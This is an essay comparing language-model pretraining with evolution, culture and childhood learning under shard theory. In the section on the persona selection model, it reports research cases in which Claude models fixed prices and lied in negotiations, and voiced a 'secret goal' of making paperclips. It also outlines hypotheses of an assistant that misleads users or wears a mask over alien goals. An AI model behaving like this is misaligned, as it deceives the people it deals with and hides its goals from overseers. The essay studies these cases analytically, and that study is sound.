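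Miller also points out that heritability often increases with age. For intelligence, it rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood. He thinks shard theory implies the opposite, because he reads it as saying that genes set up the reward circuits before birth and experience then takes over. He also cites imaging evidence of genetic influence on structure throughout the cortex, which he takes to contradict the claim that the cortex starts out random.

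Pope was surprised that anyone read shard theory as a blank-slate view. His rough guess was that genes explain about half the variation in any trait, including values. He said that the theory is about how genes influence values and probably rules out only extreme genetic determinism.

Byrnes suggested how this might work. Suppose Alice has innate reward circuitry that would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her, but her childhood is sheltered and she never comes across them. By adulthood she has read more and met more people, so she is much more likely to have encountered these ideas and liked them. The heritability of political views would then rise with age, although no gene encodes a political opinion. Byrnes said he didn't know what kind of reward circuitry could have this effect. He added that the circuitry changes as people develop, most obviously at puberty.

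Genes could also vary the settings of the learning process. Another commenter suggested that people differ in how strongly curiosity drives them and in how long each brain region stays easy to change, and that small differences in either could have large effects later. On the imaging studies, Byrnes accepts that the large-scale wiring of the cortex is mostly or entirely innate, which is compatible with random synapses inside each region.

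These replies show that high heritability is compatible with shard theory. But they also imply that almost any result from twin studies would fit the theory, so such studies can't do much to support it. Heritability also measures differences between people, so it is little help in judging whether values that nearly everyone shares are innate. Most of these studies compare people within one culture, as another commenter noted, so they can't show how much that culture contributes to the values its members share.

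Miller's better objection, which doesn't depend on the numbers, was that the genome only has to build a brain that will reliably come to fear death in the kind of world where people grow up. It doesn't have to find the concept of death in an adult brain. Lungs need air with the right mix of gases to develop properly, but it would be odd to say that they learn their structure from the air. Turner agreed that evolution favoured genes that tend to produce, for instance, people who care more about their own group. He denied only that the genome can specify a circuit that fires exactly when a person thinks about death. So they disagreed mainly about how genes produce such outcomes.

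Even Miller's account gives little support to the idea that pretraining supplies innate structure. On his view, a newborn is strongly disposed to develop certain values but needs a normal environment to do so. A base model has already learned from its environment and has the finished concepts.

### How a rat comes to want salt

The salt-deprived rats that Pope described show in more detail how genes can influence what an animal wants without encoding the thing it wants. *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (Byrnes, 2020) recounts Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge's experiment on rats that had never been short of salt. A lever appeared, with a distinctive sound, just before each salty spray, and the rats learned to hate it. One pressed itself against the opposite wall. When an injection then made the rats feel severely deprived of salt, they almost immediately went to the lever, jumped on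 it and gnawed it, although this time there was no spray.

Ordinary reinforcement doesn't explain this, because nothing good had ever followed the lever. The rats had no other rat to imitate, and they can't have had an innate response to levers.

Other experiments had similar results. According to *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), rats that had once tasted something sour or bitter mixed with salt sought out the sour or bitter taste when they lacked salt, even if they had never tasted salt while deprived of it. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that a salty solution pushed the activity of certain dopamine cells below its usual level in rats with normal sodium levels. In depleted rats, the solution produced peaks larger than those the researchers had seen with sugar.

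Byrnes's preferred explanation has three parts:

1. The genome wires the taste buds to a small learning module elsewhere in the brain, so that the module gets a signal whenever the rat tastes salt.
2. The module also receives input from a more or less random assortment of cortical neurons. Over the rat's life, it learns which patterns of activity in them tend to come just before the taste of salt. After a few sprays, these include the pattern for the lever.
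3. An innate circuit issues reward when the module detects such a pattern and the body lacks salt. The reward depends on whether the expectation of salt is growing, so the rat gains by turning a vague idea of salt into a plan and loses by dropping it.

The module thus learns a pointer to whatever predicts salt in that rat's environment. The genome contains no information about levers, and it doesn't need to specify where in the cortex the rat will represent one.

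This is only a sketch. Byrnes had changed his mind about which brain regions are involved before 2024, when he marked the essay as deprecated because of its "mistakes and confusions". The behaviour is better established than the mechanism, and psychologists have a less specific account of the behaviour. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) credits Frederick Toates with proposing in the 1980s that a learned cue attracts an animal more strongly when its body needs what the cue predicts.

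The experiment is hard for a strict version of shard theory to explain. The rats' attraction to the lever counts as a value in Pope and Turner's broad sense, because it influenced their behaviour in a particular context, but past rewards for approaching the lever had not built it up. Shard theory can account for this if it allows innate circuits to reward a thought based on a learned prediction, as Pope did when he discussed the rats. Reward then does more than strengthen whatever worked before.

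The rats also show a difference between evolution and pretraining. A rat's genome determines when salt is valuable to it, but the rat has to learn what leads to salt. During pretraining, a model learns which events lead to which, along with a good deal of human behaviour, and its developers decide afterwards what to reward.

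## The view that pretraining is cultural inheritance

Most of what a base model learns about human behaviour comes from what people have written down, so pretraining looks a lot like the way each generation learns the knowledge and customs of the one before. Pope and Turner acknowledge in their 2022 essay that people also pick up values by "cultural osmosis or imitation", but they postpone the subject and leave this kind of learning out of shard theory. The baby in their juice example develops her values from tasting juice, not from what other people tell her.

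### Culture as training data

Pope returned to culture in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Most animals pass on only their genes, but people also pass on part of what they have learned. Pope compares this to knowledge distillation, in which developers train a new network on the outputs of an older one. Each generation gets better training data from the previous one than it would find by itself.

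Pope compares the speed of cultural and biological evolution using his rough estimate of 1.2 billion brain updates for each evolutionary step. If only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns enters the shared culture, that equals about 120,000 updates, so Pope concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. The update rate and the fraction are both guesses, and the calculation assumes that a brain update carries as much information as an evolutionary step, though Pope thinks it probably carries more. Even if his answer is a thousand times too high, culture still advances about 100 times faster.

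Pope used distillation to explain human progress, but it also describes pretraining fairly well. A distilled network learns to reproduce its teacher's behaviour without going through the teacher's training. If the teacher learned from reward, the student can acquire the resulting behaviour without receiving any. In the cultural inheritance view, the teachers are the people who wrote the pretraining text. Years of reward shaped what they cared about, and the base model learns to predict what they would write. The main difference is that a distilled network usually has one teacher, whereas a base model has millions who often disagree.

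### A library or an heir?

The best-known case for treating language models as part of culture is *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025). It groups these models with writing, print, internet search, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one number and loses most of the detail. A language model similarly condenses an enormous body of text, and it also lets people rework the result, for example by turning ornate prose into plain language. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

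Shalizi (2025), one of the four, defines a cultural technology as one that changes how culture passes from mind to mind. He considers language models more a new form of information retrieval than minds.

This thesis supports only half of the mapping. It implies that a base model's contents come from other people, but also that the model passes on values without holding any, as a library does. Farrell and colleagues say that individual people create new beliefs and values, which cultural technologies then transmit and organise. Farrell and Shalizi go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, calling it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. If they are right, a base model has no values of its own, and shard theory doesn't apply to it.

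The comparison with a library fits a base model better than it fits the systems that developers build from one. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to maximize profit in a simulated business, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations to lower its costs. It may well have learned these tactics from text about people who used them, but it also used them itself, which a library can't do. The claim about where a model's contents come from is therefore more secure than the claim that a model can't become an agent.

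### A repertoire of characters

That example comes from *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), in which Marks, Lindsey and Olah, of Anthropic, describe how a model might inherit more than information. They claim that a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training, they say, then refines one of these, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. They don't claim that the idea is new.

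To illustrate the first claim, they gave a base model the opening of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. In the model's continuation, David wrote a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model needed some representation of what Linda and David each wanted and what David was hiding.

Traces of inherited characters also turn up in finished assistants. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When the researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing "my secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock goal of rogue AIs in stories and thought experiments. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged that goal,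 so the model probably took it from what people have written about AI. Its cultural inheritance includes expectations about how AIs behave.

Studies of models' internal activity also support this view. Marks and colleagues cite work by Lu and others, who found a direction in models' activations that tracks how Assistant-like the current character is. The same direction exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for personality traits form early in pretraining, and that researchers can still use them to steer the model after post-training. The paper concludes that pretraining "sets the persona" and that post-training "only tunes its volume".

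The word "only" understates what post-training does. If an early direction for cruelty still works in the finished assistant, the model has kept its way of representing cruelty, but how cruel the assistant is depends on how strongly that direction is activated. Marks and colleagues add that representations from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret than ones post-training creates, which would make inheritance look more complete than it is.

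They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains, and they describe a range of possibilities:

- **The operating system:** the network is a neutral simulator, and any goals belong to the characters it simulates.
- **The router:** post-training adds a simple mechanism that switches between characters, and the switching can serve a goal that none of them has. Suppose that developers train a model to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to switch, whenever the subject comes up, to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. The assistant would then mislead users although no character was lying.
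- **The shoggoth:** the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant as a mask. (The name comes from a tentacled monster in horror fiction.)

These possibilities matter for the cultural mapping because a goal that belongs to no character didn't come from the people who wrote the text. One experiment suggests that post-training also affects what a model writes outside the Assistant's lines. The researchers wrote a user message in which a coin flip would choose between two tasks, a probability question about dice for heads and a script for poisoning a city's water for tails. They stopped the message just before the result and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete it. The model wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across many versions of the test, it favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model gave each side roughly even odds.

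The Assistant's preferences might have leaked into other text, or the network might have acquired preferences of its own. Marks and colleagues don't think their evidence shows which is true. They also expect that much heavier post-training would make goals that don't come from any inherited character more likely. Networks can learn to play Go at a superhuman level from reward alone, without seeing any human games, so a system doesn't need culture to become good at pursuing a goal.

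### How a child acquires a norm

Marks and colleagues compare the Assistant to a child who learns from role models, and recommend giving it better ones. But a child who learns from a role model does several things that a base model doesn't. Suppose a girl learns to share her juice after watching an older cousin share his.

She first has to pay attention to her cousin rather than to someone else. People tend to prefer learning from those whom others respect, copy and attend to, because respect is a rough guide to success. *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige* traces this idea to Boyd and Richerson, and credits Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White with developing it. The preference can vary by subject. According to *The pervasive role of social learning in primate lifetime development*, Henrich and Broesch found that people in Fiji preferred to learn about fishing and growing yams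 from men, and about medicine from women.

Young children are selective too. Oláh and Király (2019), in *Young Children Selectively Imitate Models Conforming to Social Norms*, showed 45 three-year-olds videos of two people, one who used tools conventionally and one who used them oddly. Both people then demonstrated how to build a tower, and their methods differed in one way. The children were more willing to copy the conventional person, whether or not that person seemed to be teaching them. In *Do Children Copy an Expert or a Majority?*, 24 of 44 children copied a competent demonstrator on both trials and 4 copied an incompetent one on both. The other 16 copied each demonstrator once, so the preference was not absolute. Children also copy behaviour they have not seen rewarded. *On the origin of the reward function* recounts an experiment by Albert Bandura and colleagues in which children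 watched someone attack a doll. Nobody rewarded or punished the attacker, but the children were later more aggressive towards the doll than children who had seen no attack.

A base model has no such preference. It learns to predict every author in its training text, and an author's influence depends on how much of the text resembles their writing, not on whether people admired them. This could affect which values the model picks up. *The Big Man Mechanism* describes research on university sports teams in which prestigious members tended to be kind and even-tempered, unlike members who had gained their status through dominance. If that holds more widely, a child who copies prestigious people learns from people who are kinder and more even-tempered than average, while a base model also learns from bullies. The model can learn which people others admire, but only as another fact that helps it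 predict text.

Next, the girl has to work out what her cousin cares about and start to care about it herself. *Cultural Incentive Learning* (Rigoli and Lennon, 2025) describes an experiment that seems to isolate this step. Children aged three to five received a plastic disc for each correct answer, but the discs didn't affect how well they did. They then watched other children receive discs but couldn't see what those children were doing. Afterwards, the prospect of a disc improved their performance. Rigoli and Lennon infer that the children concluded that their peers wanted the discs, and so came to want them too.

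A base model can make the same inference, as its story about Linda and David shows. But it learns to continue the story from either person's point of view, and nothing in pretraining leads it to adopt one person's aims over the other's.

Finally, other people respond to what the girl does. Her mother smiles when she shares and frowns when she grabs. In shard theory's terms, a smile can trigger reward and strengthen the thoughts that led to sharing. Seeing what happens to other people can have a similar effect. In another experiment that Rigoli and Lennon describe, children watched others receive a reward after a visual cue, and later worked to see the cue even when no reward followed. Rigoli and Lennon think stories work this way too, and give the example of *Little Red Riding Hood*, which taught French peasants the value of being shrewd.

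Approval alone may not be enough to make a norm last. *Value Internalization* (2024) describes simulated agents that learned navigation tasks using temporary social rewards. When the rewards stopped, an ordinary reinforcement learner lost the behaviour. The paper proposes that children avoid this by learning a model of their caregiver's rewards, which keeps rewarding them when the caregiver isn't there. If so, the girl might share her juice even when nobody is watching.

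Pretraining text contains many smiles and frowns, and a base model learns to predict them, but they don't shape its behaviour as they shape the girl's. If a character in a story grabs the juice and her mother scolds her, training makes both the grabbing and the scolding more probable in similar stories. Approval starts to change what the model tends to do only in post-training, when training reinforces the responses that raters and reward models score higher. Developers also choose at that stage which character to train the model to play. Pretraining thus resembles the part of cultural learning in which a child finds out how people behave, and post-training supplies much of the rest, including the effect of approval on behaviour.

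### Is culture part of lifetime learning?

The strongest objection to this mapping is that human culture isn't a separate source of values. The girl watches her cousin through the same senses she uses to see the juice, and reward shapes her learning the whole time. If pretraining resembles her exposure to culture, it resembles part of her early life, which is how Pope himself maps it. His account of distillation supports the objection, because in it he treats culture as training data for learning within a lifetime.

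Copying may even work through the same machinery as reward. Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020), in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, had people choose repeatedly between two abstract symbols, one of which was more likely to win them a point. Between their own turns, participants saw another player's choices but not whether those choices won. (The other player was really a computer.) The researchers then compared three explanations of how people imitate. Seeing a choice might briefly nudge the next decision, or it might help the participant to build a model of what the other player prefers. Or it might directly raise the value that the participant gives to the chosen symbol:

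$$Q(d) \leftarrow Q(d) + \alpha_i\,[1 - Q(d)]$$

Here d is the symbol the other player chose, Q(d) is the value the participant gives it, and α is the strength of imitation. Each observed choice moves Q(d) closer to 1, as though the participant had won with that symbol. When the other player was skilled and picked the better symbol 80 per cent of the time, this model fitted people's behaviour best. When the other player picked it only 20 per cent of the time, a model that ignored the other player fitted best.

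Participants had to match each choice they saw before they could continue, including the unskilled player's. They didn't learn to imitate that player, which suggests that the imitation wasn't just a habit of pressing the same button. More seriously, choosing symbols for points is very different from learning to be fair, and the study fitted equations to people's choices without measuring their reward circuitry. Still, the result suggests how shard theory could fill the gap that Pope and Turner left. "Cultural osmosis" might be ordinary reinforcement in which another person's choice, rather than sugar, serves as the reward.

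I think the objection holds for the learning process. People have no separate stage of cultural inheritance that corresponds to pretraining, and their cultural learning is more selective than pretraining and more closely tied to reward.

Pretraining data still differs from a baby's sensory data in its content. Nobody's values affect how juice falls when a baby watches it spill, but a base model reads about spilled juice because someone chose to write about it, and that person's history of reward influenced the choice. Some text, such as weather records, reveals little about anyone's values, but in much of it people praise, blame, persuade and explain themselves. The early-lifetime mapping treats pretraining text as a substitute for sights and sounds, from which a learner gets concepts that reward can later attach to values. If the text also reflects other people's rewards, a base model can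 acquire patterns of valuing along with the concepts, and those patterns should depend on who wrote the text and what they wrote about. Marks and colleagues cite evidence of this from Tice and others, who found that more descriptions of well-behaved AIs in the pretraining text led to a better-behaved assistant.

The writers can now include language models. Text about earlier chatbots also enters later models' training data, and Marks and colleagues think it already influences the characters those models play. This is closer to Pope's picture of one generation teaching the next, except that some of what later models inherit came from the post-training of earlier ones.

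For shard theory, this means that reward could be the original source of a base model's values even though the model never received any. The theory could be right about the writers without explaining how the model came to write as they do. Rigoli and Lennon argue that imitation tends to preserve a society's values, while people's own rewards and punishments change them when circumstances change. If juice began to make the girl ill, her juice-shard would weaken, but inherited values would lack this kind of correction. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our bodies" and "our biology", as a person would, but it has no tongue or stomach through which juice could change its values.

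## The view that pretraining has no single human counterpart

A base model learns concepts through prediction, as an infant does. But it starts post-training with more ability than any newborn has, and it gets its behaviour from people's writing. Some researchers conclude that no one part of a human life matches pretraining. They may mean that pretraining falls somewhere between the human processes, or that it is a kind of learning people don't have.

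### A place between evolution and learning

Amodei takes the milder position. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei*, from February 2026, he described human adaptation as a spectrum that runs from evolution through long-term and short-term learning to immediate reaction. In his view, a language model's phases fall on the same spectrum but at different points from the human ones. He suggested that pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it both lie somewhere between evolution and human learning, and he placed in-context learning between long-term and short-term human learning.

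Amodei gave two reasons. A language model starts from random weights, whereas a human brain starts with its regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs, so a model has to learn some of what people inherit. A model also trains on trillions of tokens, and no person sees that many words. Yet a trained model learns well from a prompt of up to a million tokens. Amodei said he didn't have the full answer and that the puzzle probably doesn't matter.

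His point about random weights is weaker if Byrnes is right that the fine wiring of the cortex also starts out random. The number of words pretraining needs is harder to dismiss, but it mainly shows that pretraining is a less efficient form of learning.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the AI company SSI, said in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025) that he didn't think pretraining had a human analogue. When Patel suggested childhood and evolution, Sutskever saw similarities to both but also big differences. He said a fifteen-year-old has had a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and wouldn't make some of the mistakes that models make.

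Sutskever recalled reading about a man who stopped feeling emotion after brain damage. The man still spoke well and could solve small puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever thought this might mean that evolution hard-codes part of the way people judge how well they are doing, and he wasn't sure that pretraining could supply the same thing.

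A single patient, recalled imperfectly, is weak evidence, but the example suggests a difference that matters for shard theory. In that theory, the genome contributes to values mainly by building reward circuitry. Pretraining gives a model much of what people learn, but it has no obvious equivalent of that circuitry. Describing pretraining as "between" evolution and learning hides this difference.

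### From observation to behaviour

Byrnes (2025) argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that pretraining differs in kind from human learning because it "magically transmutes observations into behavior". If the next letter in the training text is "a", the update makes the network more likely to output "a" in that context. A person who listens to someone speak also learns to predict what comes next, but her predictions are about incoming sounds. To say the words herself, she has to send commands to her mouth, and there is no straightforward way to translate her predictions into those commands.

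People do imitate each other. Byrnes says they do it because they want to, consciously or not, and that this desire ultimately comes from reward. A teenager is more likely to take up skateboarding if someone she admires does it, and less likely if someone she despises does. In another of Byrnes's examples, an onlooker sees Ahmed queue for ice cream and learns that people who join the queue get some, but this gives her a reason to join only if she already likes ice cream. Most people also want to fit in, so seeing Ahmed in the queue may make it more or less appealing to them. Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives, which some people lack.

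If he is right, Pope's mapping has a gap. In the juice story, the baby learns a model of the pouch through prediction and learns to reach for it through reward. In pretraining, the same update that teaches a language model what people say about juice also makes it more likely to say those things, so it gains knowledge and behaviour together, before it has anything like a desire.

However, this depends largely on the model working with text. A language model reads and writes the same tokens, so its prediction of someone else's next word can serve directly as its own next word. A network trained to predict video would learn what walking looks like but not which motor commands produce it. Byrnes mentions that Owain Evans and Jacob Steinhardt made a similar point by showing a frame from a film and asking what actions were being performed. Pope's claim that his comparison extends easily to images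 may therefore hold for concepts but not for behaviour. Turner's plan for a diamond-making AI included a separate imitation step, which a robot would probably need.

Byrnes's claim that human imitation always comes from reward is less secure. It fits what Najar and colleagues found for simple choices between symbols, but people also pick up accents and catchphrases without any obvious wish to. Byrnes allows for unconscious and indirect motives, which could explain such cases but also make his claim hard to test.

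### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, reaches a similar conclusion from animals. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), he said that animals learn by prediction and by trial and error, but not from examples of the right action. An infant waves her hands and moves her eyes, and nothing shows her which movements she should have made. Patel objected that children try to copy the sounds their mothers make. Sutton replied, as Byrnes argues about the mouth, that a baby may want to make the same sound but has no example of the action that would produce it.

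Patel asked whether school counted as training data. Sutton took back the word "never" but called formal schooling an exception that shouldn't guide a theory. Patel then described Joseph Henrich's account of Arctic seal hunting, in which young hunters have to copy their elders because the hunt has too many steps for anyone to work out alone. Sutton agreed with this account but considered such copying a small addition to prediction and trial and error. He said that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

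He may be right about intelligence, but copying could be rare in nature and still matter a great deal for human values. Unlike squirrels, people have views on fairness and on how to treat a guest, and they learn many of these norms from each other.

Sutton's objection also applies to supervised fine-tuning, in which developers show the model exactly the response they want. This is even further than pretraining from how he thinks animals learn. The reinforcement learning in post-training comes closer to his picture than any other part of the usual training process.

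He also disputes the idea, central to Pope's mapping, that a base model learns to predict its environment. He thinks it learns to predict only what a person would say, not what would happen next. But a lot of text describes results, and a written conversation contains the reply as well as the remark, so pretraining also teaches the model to predict what happens next.

### Comparing one property at a time

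A defender of one of the other mappings can answer that an analogy only needs to hold for the property in question. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, Pope says that every analogy for AI is far from perfect, and he starts from the relationship he wants to learn about. For values, that is the relationship between a learner's training and what the learner ends up valuing.

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* adds a stricter condition, that one case is no evidence about another if its result depended on a mechanism the other lacks. Pope imagines a company whose cars explode because the insane space clowns who run it use landmines as hubcaps. Its accidents are no evidence about the safety of other companies' cars, which don't have landmines on their wheels.

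Pope uses this test against the analogy with evolution, but it also limits his own comparison. Prediction builds concepts in both infants and models, perhaps by similar means, so what we know about how children acquire concepts might apply to pretraining. But pretraining contains no reward, so what we know about how reward builds children's values would not apply.

Four properties matter most for shard theory:

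| Property | A child, according to shard theory | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| What exists before reward | Reflexes, and a cortex whose fine wiring is random | Concepts, plans and a wide range of behaviour |
| Whose behaviour the learner picks up | Mostly her own, through her own attempts | That of the people who wrote the text |
| When reward acts | From the start, alongside prediction | After most of the training on prediction |
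| How much reward changes | It builds reflexes into values | Disputed |

No mapping is best on every row. Innate structure fits the timing of reward, since evolution shapes a person's genome before her life begins, but evolution doesn't give a newborn finished concepts. Cultural inheritance explains whose behaviour the model picks up, but a child absorbs her culture while reward is already shaping her. Early lifetime learning best explains how the concepts form, but it fits the first three rows poorly. It is reasonable to use one mapping to predict what a model will know and another to predict how feedback will change it.

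The last row depends partly on how one measures change. Byrnes attributes 99 per cent of a current model's competent output to imitation of what people would write in similar circumstances, and 1 per cent to post-training. He illustrates this with a difficult mathematical proof and some numbers that he admits are guesses. An untrained network would produce the proof with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining raises this to 0.1 per cent, training on preferences to 1 per cent, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to 30 per cent. The contributions can be measured in bits, where each bit is one doubling of the probability:

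$$\log_2\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-50}} \approx 156 \qquad\qquad \log_2\frac{0.3}{10^{-3}} \approx 8$$

Pretraining thus supplies about 156 of the 164 bits, or 95 per cent. Byrnes's figure is 99 per cent, but the difference hardly matters because the numbers are invented.

The bigger problem is that counting bits is a poor way to measure changes in values. Suppose a base model is equally likely to continue a letter kindly or cruelly. Pretraining has already used a great many bits to rule out meaningless continuations. Making the model always choose the kind letter takes just one more bit. By this measure post-training has done almost nothing, even though the model would otherwise have written a cruel letter half the time.

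Computing power is not a good measure either. Sutskever thought, based on what people say on Twitter, that companies now use more of it for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. He and Byrnes point out that much of the computing power used for reinforcement learning goes into generating long attempts, each of which teaches the model relatively little. Byrnes adds that preference training uses far less computing power than pretraining, and that developers set it up to keep the weights from drifting far. He expects imitation to explain less of what models do if reinforcement learning grows enough.

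There is also some evidence that pretraining is hard to undo. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites Ji and others, who found that language models resist further training and tend to revert to behaviour they learned in pretraining. But a tendency that is hard to remove can still have little influence on what the finished model normally does.

### Is a conversation the model's lifetime?

The table counts post-training as part of the model's lifetime, but that lifetime could instead be limited to in-context learning. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, compares pretraining to evolution because both are slow and can lose earlier gains. He compares lifetime learning to inference, when a finished model processes the tokens in its context much as a brain processes a stream of experience.

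Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *Predictability Shapes Adaptation*, similarly compare what a model stores in its weights to what a species stores in its genes, and in-context learning to plasticity, the ability of one genotype to produce different traits in different conditions. Genes tend to encode the stable features of an environment, while plasticity is more useful where conditions change and reliable cues signal the change. By analogy, a model might store the rules of grammar in its weights and learn the name of a story's main character from the context. Their comparison concerns when each way of adapting is useful, not where values come from.

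If a conversation is the model's lifetime, as Patel also suggested, then both pretraining and post-training correspond to evolution. A rater's preference for polite answers would act like natural selection rather than like a mother's smile at her child. Anything like a juice-shard would have to form during the conversation, perhaps with a user's thanks in place of sugar, and would disappear when the conversation ended.

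One objection is that little of what a model knows comes from its context. A commenter in the online discussion *A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent* estimated that people acquire about 99.9 per cent of what they know, measured by the strengths of their synapses, from their own experience. A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining. The commenter was thinking of prompts of hundreds or thousands of tokens. The million tokens that Amodei mentions are much more than that, but still only a few megabytes of text.

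In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes treats human lifetime learning as an essential part of the algorithm that a person runs, not as a search that finishes before she starts to think. People's brains keep rewiring as they use them. A language model can adapt a good deal during a conversation, but its weights don't change.

Pope's test about mechanisms also counts against the comparison, at least for values. Natural selection never acts directly on what an animal has learned, whereas reinforcement learning in post-training strengthens the outputs that led to reward. That is much closer to how sugar reinforces a baby's reach for the juice pouch. In-context learning may be a good model of how people adjust to a new situation, but post-training is the more likely counterpart to the way reward shapes their values.

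## Whether predicting text counts as reinforcement

A base model can continue an affectionate letter in the same tone, but under shard theory it has a shard for affection only if past reinforcement events built one. If next-token training contains no reinforcement events, a base model has no shards, and the theory applies only from post-training onward. If each training token counts as a small reinforcement event, a base model has already undergone trillions of them.

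The mathematics of prediction is very close to that of reward, although pretraining has no reward function and so seems not to count as reinforcement.

### Prediction written as reward

Let x be the text so far, y* the token that actually comes next, and π(y|x) the probability that the network gives to a token y. Prediction moves the weights θ in the direction that most quickly raises the log probability of the correct token:

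$$g_{\text{prediction}} = \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y^* \mid x)$$

Policy gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms, use the same ingredient. The network samples a token y from its own probabilities and receives a reward r(y). The update then makes y more likely, in proportion to the reward. Averaged over all the tokens the network might have sampled, this gives:

$$g_{\text{reward}} = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

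Now suppose that the correct token earns a reward of 1/π(y*|x) and every other token earns nothing. Only one term of the sum is left, and the probability cancels the reward:

$$\pi(y^* \mid x)\cdot\frac{1}{\pi(y^* \mid x)}\cdot\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y^* \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y^* \mid x)$$

This is the prediction update, so on average, predicting the next token is the same as reinforcement learning with this particular reward. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) derived this result for supervised fine-tuning in *On the Generalization of SFT*. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did the same for pretraining in *Diversity or Precision?*, treating each token as a complete episode with its own reward.

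The reward is unusual because it depends on how likely the network already was to choose the token. A correct token with a probability of 0.1 gets a reward of 10, while one with a probability of 0.9 gets about 1.11. By contrast, the circuit that rewards a baby for tasting sugar does not give larger rewards for movements she rarely makes.

Before a network produces probabilities, it gives each token a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Training on prediction raises the correct token's logit by 1 − π, where π is the token's current probability. An ordinary reward of 1 for the correct token raises the logit by the same amount when the network samples that token, but has no effect when it samples another, so the average increase is π(1 − π).

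| Probability of the correct token | Push from prediction | Average push from a reward of 1 | Reward that would match prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 1.11 |

Prediction pushes hardest on tokens to which the network gave a low probability. An ordinary reward has almost no effect on these tokens, because the network almost never tries them. Its average push is greatest when the network already chooses the token half the time. Reward therefore builds on behaviour the learner already has, as it did with the baby's first reach for the juice, whereas prediction can teach a network to write something it would almost never have written by itself.

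Wu, Zhou and colleagues think the factor 1/π harms fine-tuning, because a few unlikely tokens can dominate the updates. They therefore multiply each token's update by π, which cancels the factor and leaves a reward of 1 for every correct token. In the table, this replaces the pushes in the second column with those in the third. They tested the change by fine-tuning on 100,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems. A small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, averaged 15.9 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks before fine-tuning, 18.0 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6 per cent after fine-tuning with the change.

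The size of the implicit reward matters, at least for mathematics. But the model was copying other people's solutions under both methods, so the improvement can't have come from letting it generate its own. Wu and colleagues describe the comparison with reinforcement learning as "solely" a theoretical lens.

*Diversity or Precision?* applies the idea to pretraining. The researchers trained models of several sizes on 500 billion tokens, varying the reward for the correct token. A somewhat larger reward made the models more confident in their predictions, and these models later gained more from reinforcement learning on mathematics. This result gives engineers a good reason to think of pretraining in terms of reward, but it is weaker evidence that the model learns as a child does, since any change to the training objective might alter what the model learns later.

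### What the equation leaves out

The equation describes the network as sampling a token and then receiving a reward. In ordinary pretraining, the network doesn't sample anything, because the text is fixed in advance.

This difference is real but hard to find in the weight update itself. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes a method called STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) and classifies it as reinforcement learning. The model writes solutions to problems, and the developers discard those that earn no reward and train the model on the rest with the ordinary next-token objective. Training on one of the remaining solutions would change the weights in exactly the same way if a person had written it, word for word.

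If STaR involves reinforcement events and pretraining doesn't, the reason must be where the text came from. In STaR, the model generated the solution itself and the solution passed a check, so training makes the model more likely to repeat what it has already done successfully. In pretraining, someone else wrote the text, and the model may never have been likely to produce anything like it.

Pretraining also has no outcome that could reinforce earlier actions. In the juice story, reward also strengthened the earlier turn that brought the juice into view, which can't happen if each token is treated as a separate episode. The error at one token does adjust the network's computations on earlier tokens, so the network can learn to store a character's name for use in later predictions. But it can't learn that one remark led to a better conversation than another, because it didn't make either remark.

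And the correct token is always another person's action. An unkind reply earns the same implicit reward as a kind one, provided that somebody wrote it. Suppose that the same opening appears in many letters, that half of them continue with a kind word and half with a cruel one, and that the network considers only these two words. When the kind word is correct, its logit goes up by 1 − π, where π is now the probability of the kind word. When the cruel word is correct, the kind word's logit goes down by π. The average push is:

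$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\pi) - \tfrac{1}{2}\pi = \tfrac{1}{2} - \pi$$

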